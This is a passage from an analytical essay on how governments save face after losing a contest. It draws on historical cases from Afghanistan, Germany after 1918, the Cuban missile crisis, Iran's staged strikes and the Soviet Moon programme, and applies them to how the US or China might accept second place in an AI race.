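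Mikhail Gorbachev prepared opinion gradually for a withdrawal from Afghanistan and put off the question of fault. In February 1986 he told a party congress that the war was a "bleeding wound". A year later he told the Politburo that this was not the time to discuss who was to blame. Andrei Gromyko, the only survivor of the five leaders behind the invasion, conceded at the same meeting that sending troops had been a mistake, but pointed out that the Afghan government had asked for them 11 times.

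In a televised statement on 8 February 1988, Gorbachev gave the public a gentler account, presenting the withdrawal as the result of progress in negotiations and of the Afghan government's own policy of reconciliation (Gorbachev, 1988, *Gorbachev Statement on Afghanistan*). He praised the soldiers' heroism and promised to look after veterans and bereaved families, but did not mention a defeat or a mistake. In May, a confidential letter to party members admitted that the original decision had overlooked important facts about Afghan history and ethnic divisions. The Soviet parliament did not condemn the invasion until December 1989, ten months after the troops had left. By then Gromyko had died too, so nobody with a living patron had to take the blame.

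The Geneva Accords of April 1988 made the Soviet retreat from Afghanistan look like part of an international settlement. Moscow had expected the United States to stop arming the rebels in return, but Washington announced that it would continue for as long as the Soviet Union armed the government in Kabul. Gorbachev reportedly felt betrayed. He went ahead anyway, and when the American letter came before the Politburo, nobody objected. Halliday reports that Gorbachev won popular credit for the withdrawal. For several years, Soviet leaders had apparently overestimated how humiliating it would be, at least in the eyes of their own public.

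Continued Soviet aid to Kabul postponed the visible defeat. The Afghan government, led since 1986 by Mohammad Najibullah, survived on Soviet weapons until the aid ended after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. It fell in April 1992, more than three years after the Soviet withdrawal and four months after the Soviet Union dissolved. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB and one of the coup's leaders, had pushed hard for helping Najibullah. He had larger grievances by the time of the coup, so the withdrawal explains at most a small part of his role in it.

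Afghanistan was also easy to leave because withdrawal did not expose the Soviet Union to conquest. Casualties alone did not force it out either. Halliday notes that the war killed fewer than half as many Soviet soldiers a year as peacetime incidents did. He thinks a Soviet Union in a sounder political and strategic position could have kept fighting indefinitely, but by the late 1980s the whole system was breaking down. Saving face could delay or ease the decision to withdraw because little of the country's basic security depended on that decision.

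### Germany after 1918

Germany's military leaders protected themselves by shifting the blame for defeat in the First World War onto civilian politicians. On 29 September 1918, the country's two most powerful generals, Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, told the Kaiser that Germany needed an armistice. Ludendorff also wanted the parliamentary parties brought into the government. He told his officers that those parties were to blame for Germany's situation and should deal with the consequences. Matthias Erzberger, a Catholic politician who had called for a negotiated peace in 1917, signed the armistice on 11 November.

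Until a few weeks earlier, the German public had heard that victory was near, and German troops were still on foreign soil. In December, Friedrich Ebert, the socialist now leading the government, told returning soldiers that no enemy had overcome them. He meant it kindly, and he had reason to want the army's support. A year later Hindenburg told a parliamentary inquiry that the army had been stabbed in the back. Nationalists used the legend against socialists, democrats and above all Jews. Right-wing assassins murdered Erzberger in 1921 and the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, who was Jewish, in 1922. Hindenburg became president in 1925.

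This case didn't fit Croco's pattern, because the culpable leaders escaped blame and their successors were blamed instead. Politicians who had inherited a war that the generals had already lost faced the backstabber and sellout accusations that Cochran describes. The legend also implied that Germany could win next time if it first dealt with its enemies at home, and Adolf Hitler made that claim central to his politics.

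The legend already existed when the Depression began, and it made the republic's founders look like traitors, but it does not by itself explain the next war. The Nazis won under 3 percent of the vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work. The peace terms of 1919 had also given Germans grievances unrelated to who signed the armistice.

French officers told a similar story about Algeria, where they believed politicians had thrown away a military success, but that story never dominated French politics. One likely reason is that de Gaulle openly took responsibility for leaving and asked voters to approve it, whereas Ludendorff arranged for others to ask for peace. France also had a growing economy, and its own territory was safe. With so few cases, it is hard to say which of these factors mattered most.

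### Who could take the blame for losing an AI race?

No government has yet had to explain losing an AI race, so the following is inferred from these cases. Four culprits seem plausible, and some might deserve the blame.

| Culprit | Government that could use it most easily | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A previous government | An American president from the other party | The former governing party says its successor gave up a race it was winning |
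| Domestic AI companies | Either | Researchers and investors leave, and the country falls further behind |
| Foreign export controls | China | The public demands retaliation, perhaps over Taiwan and its chip factories |
| Theft of technology | The United States | The public demands punishment, and suspicion falls on researchers of Chinese origin |

Blaming the rival appeals to leaders because it unites the public and excuses everyone at home. China's leaders could point to their country's small share of the world's advanced chips and say that American export controls had made the contest unfair. An American president could say that China had stolen or copied its way into the lead. But a public that believes its country was cheated has reason to want revenge, and the leader who blamed the rival may find it hard to refuse.

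Shifting the blame could backfire, as the first section's example shows. In that example, a government would lose 40 in security and 30 in political standing by accepting second place, and 60 by attacking. Suppose that blaming a domestic company would reduce the political loss to 15. The total would then be 55, and the government would accept second place. Blaming the rival might reduce the political loss even more, to 10. But if it also convinced officials that the rival meant to ruin their country, the security loss they expected might rise from 40 to 55. The total would then be 65, and the government would attack. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a story that reduces the political loss can still lead to an attack if it makes officials more afraid of the rival.

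Blaming domestic targets is safer for the rival, though it may be terrible for the targets, as in Germany. The least dangerous culprit to blame is probably one that nobody can punish much, such as a retired leader or an abandoned strategy. Gorbachev could wait until the men who had made the decision were dead, and de Gaulle could blame a constitution.

A leader could also accept responsibility. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who claimed blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. This fits the evidence that voters will forgive a retreat with a good explanation, but it is less reassuring for a leader who mainly fears a coup.

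### Elections, succession and time

The United States changes presidents often, and the constitution limits each to two elected terms. A new president from the other party would have no political ties to the old one and could accuse them of wasting the lead. That would be less convincing for AI than for a war that one president clearly started, because both parties have supported the AI competition. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls on China in 2022, and the Trump administration later promised to win the race.

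Frequent elections also give opposition parties a reason to say that the president is losing to China, because the accusation can win votes. This makes accepting second place more politically damaging while he is still in office. A president facing that accusation a few months before an election might prefer a risky act of sabotage to admitting that the country is behind, especially if he expected the sabotage to stay secret until after the vote.

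Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. He cannot easily blame a predecessor for an AI strategy that he adopted himself, and a successor from the same party would still be culpable under Croco's definition. The party has managed this before. In 1981, five years after Mao Zedong's death, it declared him chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution but ranked his achievements above his mistakes, and it blamed much of the harm on associates who had died or already stood trial. This let his successors change course while preserving the party's claim to rule, but only after he had died.

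While Xi remains in power, he could dismiss ministers, as Quiroz Flores and colleagues describe, or punish companies and local officials, but he may not need to. According to *War outcomes and leader tenure*, a war's effect on a leader's survival depends on how easily his country's institutions allow him to be removed, and well-protected autocrats tend to keep their jobs whatever the result. Xi's control over the party and the army suggests that he could accept a setback more safely than most leaders. The danger would come from a split in the elite that outsiders could not see, and a leader who fell that way would have much worse prospects than a president who lost an election.

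Both kinds of succession may be too slow. Gorbachev and de Gaulle each needed almost four years in office, Gorbachev to get his troops out of Afghanistan and de Gaulle to reach an agreement on Algeria. If an AI lead became decisive within a year, the leader who had promised to win the race would probably still be in charge when the government had to decide whether to accept defeat.

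## Secret concessions and staged retaliation

A leader with nobody else to blame can still try to disguise a retreat. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by keeping secret what Kennedy had conceded. Iran has twice ended an exchange of attacks with the United States by giving warning, firing missiles at American bases, and then announcing that it had retaliated.

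### The Cuban missile settlement

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a letter implying that he would do so if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second letter, which arrived the next morning, he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. That day a missile brought down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, and the pressure on Kennedy to attack grew.

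Kennedy publicly accepted the terms of the earlier letter and dealt with Turkey in private. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962) records his offer that the United States would lift the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty there either, but needed four or five months to withdraw the missiles and could say nothing about it in public. NATO had formally approved the missiles, and the president feared that announcing their removal immediately would tear the alliance apart.

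Robert Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, but he called this a request, not an ultimatum. Dobrynin replied that Moscow would not have accepted an ultimatum. In a commentary reprinted by the National Security Archive, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein say they think the two men chose these words to make the demand less insulting. They argue that threats alone might have failed, and that the private offer gave Khrushchev something to gain by withdrawing.

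Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October and tried to get the promise about Turkey in writing. Dobrynin delivered a private letter that mentioned the promise, but Robert Kennedy handed it back. According to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy said such a document could do "irreparable harm" to his political career if it ever came out. He offered his word instead, and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand.

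According to Burr and Nuti's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, only nine American officials knew of the deal. Nobody told Vice President Lyndon Johnson, and the secretaries of state and defence assured Congress that there had been no trade. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how Kennedy misled three former presidents and secretly edited a magazine article about the crisis. The article made famous the line that the Soviets had "blinked". Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had urged a missile trade, and the article accused him of wanting "a Munich", a phrase Kennedy had pencilled into the draft.

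The administration could not hide the removal of the missiles, so it hid the reason. In the second part of their study, Burr and Nuti (2023) show that officials told Turkey and Italy, truthfully, that the Jupiters were obsolete and that missile submarines would protect them better. Italy's Jupiters had to go too, because removing only Turkey's would have looked suspicious. Washington won over Turkey's reluctant generals with more military aid and a submarine visit to the port of Izmir. The State Department discouraged press coverage of the dismantling but advised against stopping people from photographing the trucks, since that would have created a mystery. Even the Pentagon lawyer in charge of the operation did not know its purpose. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, almost six months after the promise.

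### What the secrecy did to Khrushchev and to later policy

The secrecy helped Kennedy save face far more than it helped Khrushchev. Kennedy could make a concession he felt unable to make openly, while Khrushchev had only the American promise not to invade Cuba to show the world.

According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), two days after announcing the missiles' withdrawal, Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, "I am of the opinion that we won." He also falsely claimed that he had settled without a deal on Turkey. In his *Report given by Nikita Khrushchev to the Supreme Soviet* (1962), he argued that the missiles had been there to prevent an invasion of Cuba, so the American promise not to invade had made them unnecessary. He said both sides had made concessions, and the alternative was to behave like two billy goats who lock horns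 on a bridge and fall into the ravine.

Fidel Castro, whom nobody had consulted, was furious. He learned of the secret concession on Turkey in the spring of 1963, when Khrushchev inadvertently read him a document that mentioned it, and concluded that Moscow had used Cuba as a bargaining chip. Khrushchev's colleagues also criticized his handling of the crisis when they removed him in October 1964. Polyansky (1964), in *The Polyansky Report on Khrushchev’s Mistakes in Foreign Policy, October 1964*, complained that the Soviet Union had accepted all of the American demands, including humiliating inspections of its ships, and that Khrushchev "portrays his defeat in the Caribbean Crisis as his victory".

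Cuba was only one of the charges against Khrushchev. His son recalled, in Time's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, that the accusers also raised the Suez crisis and relations with China, and that Khrushchev replied that the leadership had made all these decisions together. The CIA (1964) reviewed the rumours about his fall and could not identify any account of the cause as clearly authentic.

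Publishing the deal might not have saved Khrushchev. Polyansky belonged to the party's ruling body, whose members had probably heard about the promise on Turkey in 1962, but he wrote as if it did not exist. Khrushchev's memoirs called the promise symbolic because the Jupiters were already obsolete. Still, a critic can easily leave out a concession that nobody is allowed to mention. The Soviet government also seems to have remembered the outcome as a humiliation. According to the memoir in Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, officials who wanted more nuclear missiles would silence doubters in later years by saying, "Remember Cuba?"

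On the American side, the secret distorted what officials learned from the crisis. Two weeks after it eased, Pentagon analysts who knew nothing about the missile trade concluded in a study that the Soviets had withdrawn because they saw they would lose a fight over Cuba. In *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Gelb and Gwertzman, 2012), Leslie Gelb argues that the myth of a victory without concessions made it harder for later presidents to compromise with enemies such as Iran. *Of Myths and Missiles* (Sestanovich, 2012) disputes this. The myth can hardly have created the American distaste for compromise, since "Munich" was already an insult in 1962, but it did hide the best available example of a compromise that worked.

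### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Rivals sometimes protect each other's secrets without an explicit agreement like the one between Kennedy and Khrushchev. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and the United States detected them but said nothing. The American intelligence documents stayed classified for about half a century, according to a Lawfare review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*.

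Carson, a political scientist, explains this by a shared fear of escalation. If Washington had announced that Soviet airmen were killing Americans, the public and Congress might have demanded a response against the Soviet Union itself. The review in Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars* describes how silence protects both governments from hawks who would insist on winning whatever the consequences. Secrecy can also signal limited aims to a rival that discovers the intervention, as Small Wars Journal (2020) explains. A government that disguises its pilots is probably not preparing to widen the war, and a rival that keeps quiet about them shows that it does not want to either.

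In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an earlier article on Korea, Carson treats secrecy as a way to create limits that can last. This secrecy resembles the tact that Goffman saw in everyday life. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* stresses Carson's point that enemies sometimes refuse to acknowledge an intervention everybody knows about, because an official statement would force them to respond.

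Carson applies the theory to outside powers' interventions in someone else's conflict, not to every limited war or covert operation. His cases are the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Sabotage of an American or Chinese AI programme would probably hit that country's own territory, where its leaders would find silence harder to justify and would also need other people to stay silent. In Korea, the two militaries controlled most of the evidence. Engineers, customers or a private security firm might be the first to notice an attack on an AI company, and none of them has the same reason to protect a rival government from embarrassment.

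### Iran's strikes on American bases

Staged retaliation is public. On 3 January 2020, an American drone killed Qasem Soleimani, Iran's most prominent general. Five days later, Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, aiming most of the missiles at Ain al-Asad. Iran had warned the Iraqi prime minister shortly beforehand, and American intelligence had also anticipated the attack, so most of the troops had dispersed or taken shelter. Nobody died, although the Pentagon eventually diagnosed about 110 service members with brain injuries.

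Iranian state television claimed that the missiles had killed 80 Americans, while the foreign minister said that Iran had "concluded" a proportionate response. President Trump announced more sanctions but no further strikes. Iran's government could tell its public that its missiles had hit an American base, while the US government could tell Americans that everyone had survived.

Iran's restrained retaliation was riskier than it looked. The American commander in the region later estimated that the missiles could have killed 100 to 150 people if some personnel had not left the base in time. A few hours after the strike, Iranian air defence troops expecting an American counterattack shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

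Iran did something similar in June 2025. The United States bombed three of its nuclear sites on 22 June, and the next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, a large American base in Qatar. Tehran said this matched the number of bombs the Americans had dropped. Iran had given notice of the attack, and most of the aircraft had already left the base. Trump said that defenders had shot down 13 of the missiles and let one go because it threatened nothing. The Pentagon later confirmed that one had hit the base, damaging a dome that housed communications equipment. Nobody died. Trump called the response "very weak", thanked Iran for the early notice and, within hours, announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

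His remark shows how much this kind of exit depends on the other side's response. If the government that is hit ridicules the attack, the attacker may feel obliged to strike harder. Iran let the insult pass in 2025, perhaps because it badly needed the fighting to end. The exit didn't resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme or its conflict with Israel, and eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again.

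### Two sides that both claim to have won

Limited retaliation can also escalate a conflict before it helps to end it. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India bombed what it described as nine terrorist camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir, and called the operation measured and non-escalatory. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian fighters that night. Over the next three days the two nuclear powers attacked each other with drones, artillery and missiles, and India struck important Pakistani air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May.

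Both governments then claimed success. India emphasised the camps and air bases it had hit, and Pakistan emphasised the planes it had brought down. They also disagreed about how the fighting had stopped. Pakistan thanked Trump for mediating, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled it directly. India later admitted losing aircraft but would not say how many. Because the losses were uncertain, each public could believe its own government's flattering account. But although India meant its opening strikes to be limited, Pakistan still felt it had to respond. Without a warning like Iran's, or some sign that a reply will be the last, each side may see its own strike as the one that makes them even.

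The war that began on 28 February 2026 left Iran much less room for a token reply. The opening American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many of its senior commanders. On 15 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum meant to end the conflict. Iran's deputy foreign minister said on state television that the enemy had failed in all its aims, and Arab News' *Iranian officials portray peace deal as strategic victory over US and Israel* (2026) reports that his colleagues also presented the deal as a triumph, not a compromise. Trump celebrated falling oil prices and a rising stock market.

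Neither government published the text, and Xinhua's *Iran, U.S. both claim win over MoU amid deep rifts* (2026) lists how their accounts differed.

| Subject | American account | Iranian account |
|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz | Ships pass free of charge for the long term | Free passage for 60 days, then charges for services |
| Lebanon | Israel need not withdraw from the south | Ending the war there is an inseparable part of the deal |
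| Highly enriched uranium | The two countries will work together to remove it | Iran will dilute it on its own territory |

The two countries also had 60 days, with a possible extension, to agree on limits to the nuclear programme and an end to American sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. *No victory, no defeat* (Hussain, 2026) reported that many analysts expected the agreement to collapse. By late June the two sides were exchanging strikes in the Gulf. On 28 June an American official said they had agreed to stop and to resume talks about the Strait of Hormuz (The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks*, 2026). That truce was failing by 8 July, when Turse (2026) published *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles*. Quiet negotiations in November raised hopes again, but in early December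 ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, an American naval blockade and continuing strikes, though less intense than at the start of the war.

The unpublished text let both governments declare victory in June, but it didn't commit them to the same terms. Control of the strait was one of the points they had left vague, and it was the subject of the dispute when fighting resumed. Vagueness did less harm in the India-Pakistan case, because the two sides only had to stop shooting. The Cuban deal had demanding terms, but Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on what each had promised and hid it only from others.

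### Could an AI concession stay secret?

A government can hide an AI setback more easily than the loss of a province. The public cannot see the gap directly, the usual measures give conflicting results, and the most advanced systems may be secret. The leading state could therefore offer a private concession, such as promising to keep a new system away from its nuclear forces or to postpone a training run. Washington and Beijing, for instance, might arrange this in confidential talks while publicly acting as if nothing had changed.

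The Jupiter case suggests such a deal works best when the visible part has another believable explanation. If the leading state postponed a training run, it could cite safety tests or a shortage of electricity, and the engineers would not need to know that the delay was part of a bargain. A concession with no innocent explanation would attract attention at once, and one with a suspicious date might too. When Henry Kissinger visited Rome in January 1963, almost everyone he spoke to believed there had been a Soviet-American deal, and some pointed to the 1 April deadline for starting to remove the missiles as a clue. Yet nobody could prove it, and Kennedy's aides did not fully admit it until 1989.

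An AI deal would probably leak sooner, because private companies own the data centres, and their executives, investors and suppliers would notice large changes in plans. If the leading state's public learned of the concession during an election campaign, its government might have to cancel it. The losing state would then be as insecure as before, and embarrassed at having accepted a worthless promise.

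Verification is harder still. The Soviet Union accepted an oral promise, but it could find out whether the missiles had left Turkey. It could also embarrass Kennedy by revealing the deal if he broke his word, although his officials had warned that any Soviet mention of it would cancel the promise. A promise not to train a more powerful model leaves much less to observe. Inspectors could help, but each one is another person who might talk, so the losing state will have trouble getting a promise that experts have checked thoroughly and very few people know about.

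Hidden concessions therefore suit cases where the losing state mainly wants more security and the leading state is too proud to provide it openly. They do little for a losing government whose main problem is its own public, because that public never hears about them. Such a government would also need an open concession, as Khrushchev needed the US promise not to invade Cuba.

### Sabotage in place of war

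A losing government might instead try to satisfy its generals or its public by doing limited damage to the rival's AI programme. Unlike the sabotage threatened under MAIM, the operation would be a final gesture, after which the government could accept second place.

Iran's example doesn't transfer easily to AI, because Iran was responding to attacks that had killed its general or destroyed its facilities, and even its enemies expected some reply. A state that falls behind in AI may not have been attacked. Unless it could point to a provocation such as a cutoff of chips or an earlier act of sabotage, the rival's public would see its staged retaliation as the first attack.

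It would also be hard for a staged attack to satisfy both pride and security. The attack has to be visible to impress the public, but a visible attack puts the rival's leaders under pressure to hit back. A warning, like those Iran gave before its strikes, would make the attack safer, but it would also give the rival time to protect its systems, so the rival would lose little ground in the race. An attack that did delay the rival would need surprise, and would give the rival more reason to retaliate. Covert sabotage could still reassure a few senior officers who knew about it, which may be enough if they are the people threatening the leader.

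A token strike can prevent open war only under narrow conditions, as the first section's example illustrates. The government there lost 40 in security and 30 in political standing by accepting second place, and 60 by attacking openly. Suppose a token strike would cut the political loss to 10 but add an expected loss of 5 from possible retaliation. Accepting second place after the strike then brings a total loss of 55, so the government avoids open war. If the expected loss from retaliation is 15 instead, the total is 65 and war looks better again.

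Sabotage has served as an alternative to open attack before. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, and reported that American officials hoped partly to persuade Israel not to bomb the plant. Iran did not respond with open war, though American prosecutors later accused hackers working for its government of attacking American banks. Iran also kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz. The sabotage may have helped to postpone an air strike, but it did not remove the reason for one. Iran was also much weaker than the two countries suspected of the sabotage, whereas a losing state that sabotaged the leader in AI would be provoking a rival that it already expected to become stronger.

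Uncertainty about who was responsible can calm a crisis or inflame it. A victim that isn't sure may prefer to call the damage an accident, as Carson's theory would suggest, but it may also blame a government that did nothing. Suppose that in a calm year a large AI project has a 10 percent chance of failing by accident and a 5 percent chance of failing through sabotage, and that the two never happen together. A failure is then twice as likely to be an accident as sabotage. If relations worsen and the chance of sabotage rises to 40 percent, the same failure is four times as likely to be sabotage as an accident. A government that retaliates whenever it is at least 75 percent sure of sabotage would do nothing in the calm year but retaliate in the tense one on the same technical evidence, and one time in five it would be punishing its rival for an accident.

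A saboteur could reduce this danger by privately admitting a limited operation and promising to do nothing more. The rival would then know who was responsible and how far the operation went, though it might publish the admission. An innocent government has no equivalent message after an accident, because it can only deny responsibility, as a guilty one would.

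## Changing what counts as winning

A government that cannot hide a setback can try to convince people that a different contest matters more. For example, a country with weaker AI models might point to how many countries build on its technology. Psychologists have studied how groups do this, and the Soviet Union did it on a large scale after losing the race to the Moon.

### Social creativity

Social identity theory starts from the idea that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Tajfel and Turner (1979), the psychologists who developed it, drew on experiments that sorted strangers into two groups on trivial grounds and asked them to divide money between anonymous members of each. Participants often accepted less money for their own group to put it further ahead of the other.

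Members of a group that compares badly can leave it, compete with the higher-ranking group, or change the comparison. Tajfel and Turner called the last of these social creativity and described three forms:

- The group chooses a new measure. In one experiment, children who had worse materials for building a hut turned their attention to the area around it.
- The group keeps the measure but reverses its value, as in the slogan "Black is beautiful".
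- The group compares itself with somebody else, usually a group that is worse off.

A group's members must first accept a new measure of success, and then outsiders must too. A higher-ranking group may resist if the measure threatens its position. Material losses are especially hard to redefine, and Tajfel and Turner noted that few poor groups would accept poverty as a virtue.

They also argued that comparisons hurt less when people see the ranking as fixed, while the second-placed team in a football league keeps comparing itself with the first because the order could change next season. This creates a problem in AI, because a state that regarded the gap as permanent might stop minding the comparison, but the same belief would also give it a motive to strike.

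*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) applies the theory to China and Russia after the Cold War. *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief based on that work, describes how both countries lost prestige in the 1990s, competed with the United States for it with little success, and then looked for ways to gain standing without challenging Washington. China joined regional organisations, sponsored talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and proposed a free trade area with South-East Asia. President George W. Bush responded with formal summits and high-level dialogues.

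Russia's attempt went badly. After the September 11 attacks, Vladimir Putin presented his country as America's equal partner against terrorism, shared intelligence and gave up bases in Cuba and Vietnam. The Bush administration did not treat Russia as an equal. It invaded Iraq without consulting Moscow and supported revolutions in countries Russia considered part of its sphere of influence. In August 2008 Russian troops entered Georgia. Larson and Shevchenko conclude that such efforts need recognition from the leading power to succeed, though Russia also had strategic reasons to resent American policy.

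In *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003), they had similarly explained Mikhail Gorbachev's "new thinking" in foreign policy as a way to raise Soviet status while the country was retrenching.

The political scientist Steven Ward argued in *Lost in Translation* (2017) that this approach misreads the psychological theory it draws on. Its users expect states to turn to geopolitical competition when others persistently deny them status, and hope that recognition will prevent it. Ward thinks little in the original theory bears on that prediction. The theory implies that status-seeking becomes geopolitical competition when people treat strategically important resources as marks of status and leaders believe they can change who has them. Advanced AI plainly meets the first condition. A government that had given up trying to catch up could still meet the second if it thought sabotage would work.

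Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, also objects to treating a state as if it were one person. Individuals respond to their country's loss of status according to their own interests and positions, so a minister of industry might welcome a new measure of success that the head of a cyber command would dismiss. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) adds that existing theories cannot explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China, because they neglect whether a country is rising or declining. China was rising when it found its new sources of prestige, whereas a state losing in AI would be looking for them while expecting to decline.

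### The secret race to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in orbit on 12 April 1961. Eight days later President John F. Kennedy asked his vice-president whether there was any space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". Kennedy chose a Moon landing. The United States was behind and changed the measure of success first, but it picked a harder contest and kept competing.

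Soviet leaders took more than three years to respond. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, they could discount American plans until May 1964, when NASA put a test version of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit. On 3 August, Nikita Khrushchev secretly approved a plan to land a cosmonaut on the Moon first, using a giant rocket, the N-1. Siddiqi (2004), a historian of the Soviet space programme, considers this decree the most influential of the programme's early years.

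The Soviet Moon programme was late, short of money and badly organised. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, was no longer on speaking terms with Valentin Glushko, a leading designer of rocket engines, and for a time the government also funded a rival Moon rocket. Korolev died in January 1966. The organisations that built spacecraft also had to build nuclear missiles, which the generals considered far more important. Marshal Andrei Grechko, who became defence minister in 1967, said, "I am against moon missions." To save time and money, the engineers never tested the first stage of the N-1 Moon rocket, with its 30 engines, on the ground. All four N-1 launches, between February 1969 and November 1972, failed.

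The second failure came on 3 July 1969, less than two weeks before Apollo 11 took off. The rocket fell back onto its launch pad and exploded. President Richard Nixon's intelligence briefing reported the failure two days later, and satellite photographs eventually showed the damage, but the Soviet press did not mention it. Soviet officials still hoped that a robot probe, Luna 15, would bring back lunar soil, but it crashed while the American astronauts were on the Moon.

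### Denial and the turn to space stations

After Apollo 11, Soviet officials claimed that their country had never tried to send people to the Moon. Cosmonauts had publicly promised to get there first, but the programme's secrecy made the denial hard to disprove. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990), many people in the West believed the denial. Radio Moscow told listeners in poorer countries that Apollo squandered stolen wealth. Officials also emphasised robotic exploration. Moon Daily describes an engineer reminding the minister in charge that the Soviet Union had chosen to explore the Moon with automatic machines, and three later probes brought back soil.

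But denial gave the public nothing to celebrate. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer at Korolev's old firm, recalled in memoirs published by NASA that the leadership badly wanted an achievement to make up for the N-1. In October 1969 three Soyuz spacecraft flew together. The main purpose was to dock two of them, but the docking failed, and a welding experiment on the third almost burned through its hull. The government celebrated the flight anyway and admitted neither problem. The Central Committee told journalists, cosmonauts and scientists that the country had "our own path, our own road" in space.

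At a Kremlin rally on 22 October, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, praised the Apollo flight and then described orbital stations as humanity's highway into space (the Press's *Co-operation In Space Urged*, 1969). His country had no station ready. A military one called Almaz was far behind schedule, with empty hulls that still needed equipment. Chertok and a few colleagues suggested filling one of these hulls with systems from the Soyuz. They took the idea to the Central Committee while their chief, whom they expected to oppose it, was on holiday. Party officials liked it partly because they needed a station they could show to the world, and Almaz was secret.

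The Soviet government ordered the new station in February 1970, and Salyut 1 reached orbit in April 1971, two years before the first American station. The only crew to live aboard died on the way home. Crews on later Soviet stations repeatedly set records for long stays in space, and a program that began as a hurried consolation became a real achievement.

Soviet leaders did not entirely accept their own story. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo* describes how work on a lunar landing continued in secret. An expert commission dropped the original plan in August 1971, but in May 1972 the chief designers adopted a more ambitious one, with landings in 1977 and eventually stays of up to a month. Engineers also studied a permanent base. In 1974 Glushko took over Korolev's old firm and cancelled the N-1, although two improved rockets were nearly ready. By then a landing would have won little glory and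 would have revealed that there had been a race. Although the government had announced its own path in space, Glushko then persuaded Brezhnev that the country needed a shuttle like the American one. The Soviet shuttle project cost 14 billion roubles over the next 12 years.

The newspaper Izvestiya acknowledged the Soviet lunar programme on 18 August 1989 (Lindroos, *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program*). According to Little (2019), in *The Soviet Response to the Moon Landing*, the denial held until that year, when American engineers visiting Moscow saw the evidence. Vasily Mishin, who had led the project after Korolev's death, told Pravda that its organisers had cared more about prestige than about science. Twenty years after the Moon landing, Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Korolev were all dead, so the truth embarrassed hardly anyone still in power.

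### Why nobody fought over the Moon

Landing on the Moon gave the United States no way to disarm the Soviet Union, which was building enough missiles in those years to match the American nuclear force. The Soviet generals who might have demanded a response to Apollo thought Moon flights were a waste of money. The American lead also didn't grow. Americans last walked on the Moon in 1972, and the landings gave them no power that would have made the next contest harder for Moscow.

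The United States also made the retreat easier. It kept its satellite photographs of the wrecked launch pad secret, mainly to protect the satellites, and it did not demand that Moscow admit defeat. The newspaper report of Brezhnev's speech also quoted former secretary of state Dean Rusk, who wanted both countries to drop the idea of a space race. He suggested that the Soviet Union explore Venus while the United States explored Mars.

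For all these reasons, the case is weak evidence about whether a new measure can prevent an attack. In the terms of the first section's example, the Soviet Union lost almost no security and would have suffered enormous harm if it had struck, so it would have stayed at peace even if it had admitted everything. The case does show that a government can move its public's attention to a new goal within months, that the new goal can become valuable, and that leaders may go on pursuing the old one in secret.

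The denial would be much harder to repeat in AI. After years of speeches and published plans, neither Washington nor Beijing can plausibly say it never tried to lead, and outsiders can test any model a company releases. Either government would have to admit it was competing and argue about what counts as winning.

### Other ways to win at AI

The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) divides the AI competition into five races, a list taken from earlier work by other analysts. A losing government could use most of these races to argue that it was ahead or soon would be.

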